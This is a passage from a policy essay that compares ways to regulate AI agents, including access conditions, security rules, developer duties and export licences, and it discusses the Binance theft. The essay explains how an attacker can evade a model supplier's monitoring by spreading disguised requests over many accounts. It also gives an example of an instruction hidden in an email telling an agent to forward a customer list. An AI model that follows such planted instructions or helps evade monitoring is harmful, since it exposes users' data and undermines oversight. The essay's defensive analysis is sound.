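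One objection is that companies would divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They admit that they have no very good answer to a second objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the leaders. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to expect such a spread. In its theoretical model, each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, so the advantage of very large models over cheap ones shrinks. If that happens, rules for a few large companies would cover less and less of the risk.

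Other critics worry about who would write the rules. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Critics of such a body expect it either to stifle the industry or to be captured by it, and Lawfare's answer is to design its governance carefully. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, the US securities industry's regulator, as an example of regulation that can keep pace with the industry it covers. That would be an advantage with coding agents, which change quickly.

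### Conditions on access to the model

A framework can't do much without a model, so a company that runs a model for others has some power over every framework that calls it. The company can check who its customers are, monitor what they ask for and suspend those who misuse the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that developers' safety policies and legal thresholds set out what a developer must do as its models improve, but barely cover who may have access to the resulting capabilities. The paper proposes tiers of access to fill this gap.

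These conditions have a large advantage over an export licence because they apply whatever framework the customer uses, including one the customer wrote. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign wrote their own framework, and Anthropic later closed their accounts.

But a framework can make monitoring harder by dividing suspicious work into ordinary-looking requests, as that one did. Suppose a monitor flags 1 per cent of an attacker's disguised requests, and the supplier suspends any account that collects three flags. An attacker who makes 300 requests from one account has about a 58 per cent chance of being caught. If the framework spreads those requests evenly over ten accounts, the chance that the supplier suspends any of them falls to about 3 per cent. Customer checks and monitoring work much better together than separately, because a supplier that knows one person is behind all ten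 accounts can add their flags together and restore the 58 per cent chance.

An attacker can respond by splitting the job among suppliers so that none sees enough to act. Suppliers could share warnings, though this would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. Customer checks also have to be in place before anyone needs them, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

Access conditions fail for open weights that people run on their own machines. Every turn of an agent's loop passes through the supplier's server when the model is hosted, but a locally run model handles the same requests on the user's own computer, and its developer receives nothing. The developer's licence may forbid cyber-attacks, but the developer cannot see a breach. The user can also leave out any safety filter that runs alongside the model, and can weaken the model's trained refusals with further training.

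Companies that rent out chips could still check customers who want to run very large open models, since a model the size of Kimi K3 needs more hardware than most people own. These checks wouldn't cover small models that run on a laptop. The value of access conditions therefore depends on how much better hosted models are than open ones. If an open model in a good framework can already do what an attacker wants, losing an account with a hosted model would barely hinder the attacker.

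### Security rules for agents in use

A government can also regulate the organisations that use agents, wherever the software came from. On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation. The policy separates decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make on its own. Users must always keep the final say. For example, a company might let an agent sort invoices on its own, require it to ask before paying one, and forbid it to change a supplier's bank details.

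The policy also proposes registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. It calls for security checks throughout the supply chain, including on access to models and the use of extension tools. Supervision would depend on how agents are used. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide what agents may do and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies mostly on self-assessment and rules set by platforms. According to Mondaq, many of these measures will need further rules before they are binding, because the document only sets out policy.

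OpenClaw, an open-source agent by an Austrian programmer, had already shown why Chinese officials wanted such rules. It can clear a user's inbox or check in for a flight, but it needs unusually broad access. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, describes notices sent in March to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some notices barred certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones connected to the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidance for users and the central bank issued its own warning.

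Security experts quoted by The Star worry that OpenClaw combines access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Suppose a bank employee's agent opens an email in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the customer list. The attack works only if the agent can read the email, access the list and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack but makes the agent less useful.

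The supply chain adds risks unrelated to how well the agent works. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that researchers found malicious installers on GitHub posing as OpenClaw, and prompts urging users to install dangerous add-ons. It relays advice to run the agent in an isolated environment, download add-ons only from trusted sources and switch off automatic updates for extensions. However, users who switch off automatic updates may also miss security fixes.

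The United States has so far relied on voluntary standards. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, started the initiative described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can work safely for their users and with one another. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a related project on logs that an investigator could use to trace an action to a particular agent, and from there to the person who gave the agent its permissions. The project would adapt existing login and authorisation standards such as OAuth, which already lets people give one program limited access to their account with another.

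Singapore's January 2026 guidance is more specific. According to Mondaq, it recommends that each agent have its own identity, that no agent have more access than the person it works for, and that a human approve irreversible actions.

Courts can enforce some limits without a special law on agents. Mondaq describes a case in which the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the defendant to stop distributing an open-source agent that used deep system permissions to control another company's chat app. The court reasoned that such an agent needs permission from the app's owner as well as the user, and it didn't accept that releasing the agent as open source automatically excused the defendant. The order can stop the developer from offering the program, but not people elsewhere who already have a copy.

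The main objection to rules on use is that they can spread paperwork across the economy. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans and other important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed one just for using a language model to help draft a job description. Security rules can avoid some of this paperwork by focusing on what an agent is permitted to do, since an agent that can only suggest text needs much less supervision than one that can move money.

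### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used one of the AI tools belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, to move through its network and steal more than $6.3 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a political provocation.

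The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the stolen credentials, but the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and got another employee to download a malicious coding assignment onto a work computer.

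On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices. On one of them they found a permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy their own container, and a script inside it carried out the theft. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

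An export licence for the tool would have made no difference, because the attackers used it where it was already installed. Customer checks by a model supplier would probably have failed too, since any requests came from a real employee's computer. A rule that an agent may do no more than its user would suit this case better. If the tool had more access than the employee whose computer the attackers controlled, that rule might have kept them off the other two machines. Requiring a second person to approve new containers might have stopped the last step, regardless of what the tool could do.

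The case is only limited evidence about agents. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool new, but notes in UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* that the rest of the attack needed no language model. The other steps relied on an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. With that much access, the attackers might have found another route to the two engineers. Much of the protection Binance needed was ordinary computer security.

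### Keeping a framework out or keeping one in

Chinese officials issued the notices against OpenClaw to keep a foreign framework away from sensitive Chinese computers, whereas they want the October draft to keep some Chinese frameworks from leaving the country. Whether a framework is safe to install is a separate question from whether it is worth protecting.

Open source weakens export controls far more than it weakens bans on use. Anyone can download OpenClaw, so an export control on it would achieve almost nothing. A state bank can still enforce a ban on it, because the bank owns its computers and can check what employees install. If an employee breaks the rule, the bank can remove the program, whereas nobody can get a secret framework back once a copy reaches a foreign rival.

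A security ban should also depend on what the software can do, not where it comes from. Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies offered their own versions of OpenClaw, and cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to businesses that built on it. A Chinese version with the same permissions has many of the same weaknesses, so banning only the foreign original would protect domestic suppliers more than it would protect data.

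Origin matters more if the concern is dependence, because a foreign supplier or its government may cut off updates or access. China's May policy encourages work on open-source frameworks and their compatibility with open-source chips and operating systems. Geopolitechs interprets this as an effort to avoid relying entirely on foreign technology. The policy also calls for Chinese participation in international standards, and Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association that works on common protocols for agents. One aim of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is American dominance of the technology, so both governments seem to regard standards as a source of influence. Buyers are safer with a standard that several suppliers support, because they can replace one supplier without rebuilding everything.

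### Matching the instruments to the aims

None of the four alternatives would stop an American company from selling a private framework to a Chinese customer that runs it with its own open-weight model. Reviewing company acquisitions wouldn't either, if the seller's ownership stayed the same. An export licence requirement could stop the sale, so premise 6 is strongest for this fairly narrow case. The premise is weak where the aim is to prevent harm, since a licence requirement does nothing about dangerous users at home or agents with too many permissions.

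The ratings below are judgements. "Dependence" includes both a supplier country's influence over its customers and a buyer country's protection against it.

| Instrument | Applied to | Harm | Lost advantage | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Weights | Partial: covers only foreign users | Strong while the weights stay secret | Gives influence, but may drive customers away |
| Export licence | Frameworks | Weak | Weak for coding agents, stronger for rare private systems | Weak: most users can switch |
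| Review of company sales | Weights | Weak | Strong against a foreign takeover | Can keep a supplier in domestic hands |
| Review of company sales | Frameworks | Weak | Strong where the team matters more than the code | Can keep a supplier in domestic hands |
| Tests of the complete agent | Weights | Strong before release | None | None |
| Tests of the complete agent | Frameworks | Strong for tested combinations only | None | None |
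| Duties on developers | Weights | Strong for the largest companies | Moderate: guards against theft | Weak |
| Duties on developers | Frameworks | Weak for small framework companies | Moderate: guards unpublished designs, but not against a sale | Weak |
| Conditions on model access | Weights | Strong if hosted, none if run locally | Moderate: can limit copying through a model's answers | Strong influence for the supplier's country |
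| Conditions on model access | Frameworks | Strong if the framework needs a hosted model | None for code the user already has | Weak: the framework can call another model |
| Security and procurement rules | Weights | Moderate: can exclude unsafe models | None | Buyer can insist on a replaceable model |
| Security and procurement rules | Frameworks | Strong on the user's own systems | None | Buyer can refuse a foreign product or require open standards |
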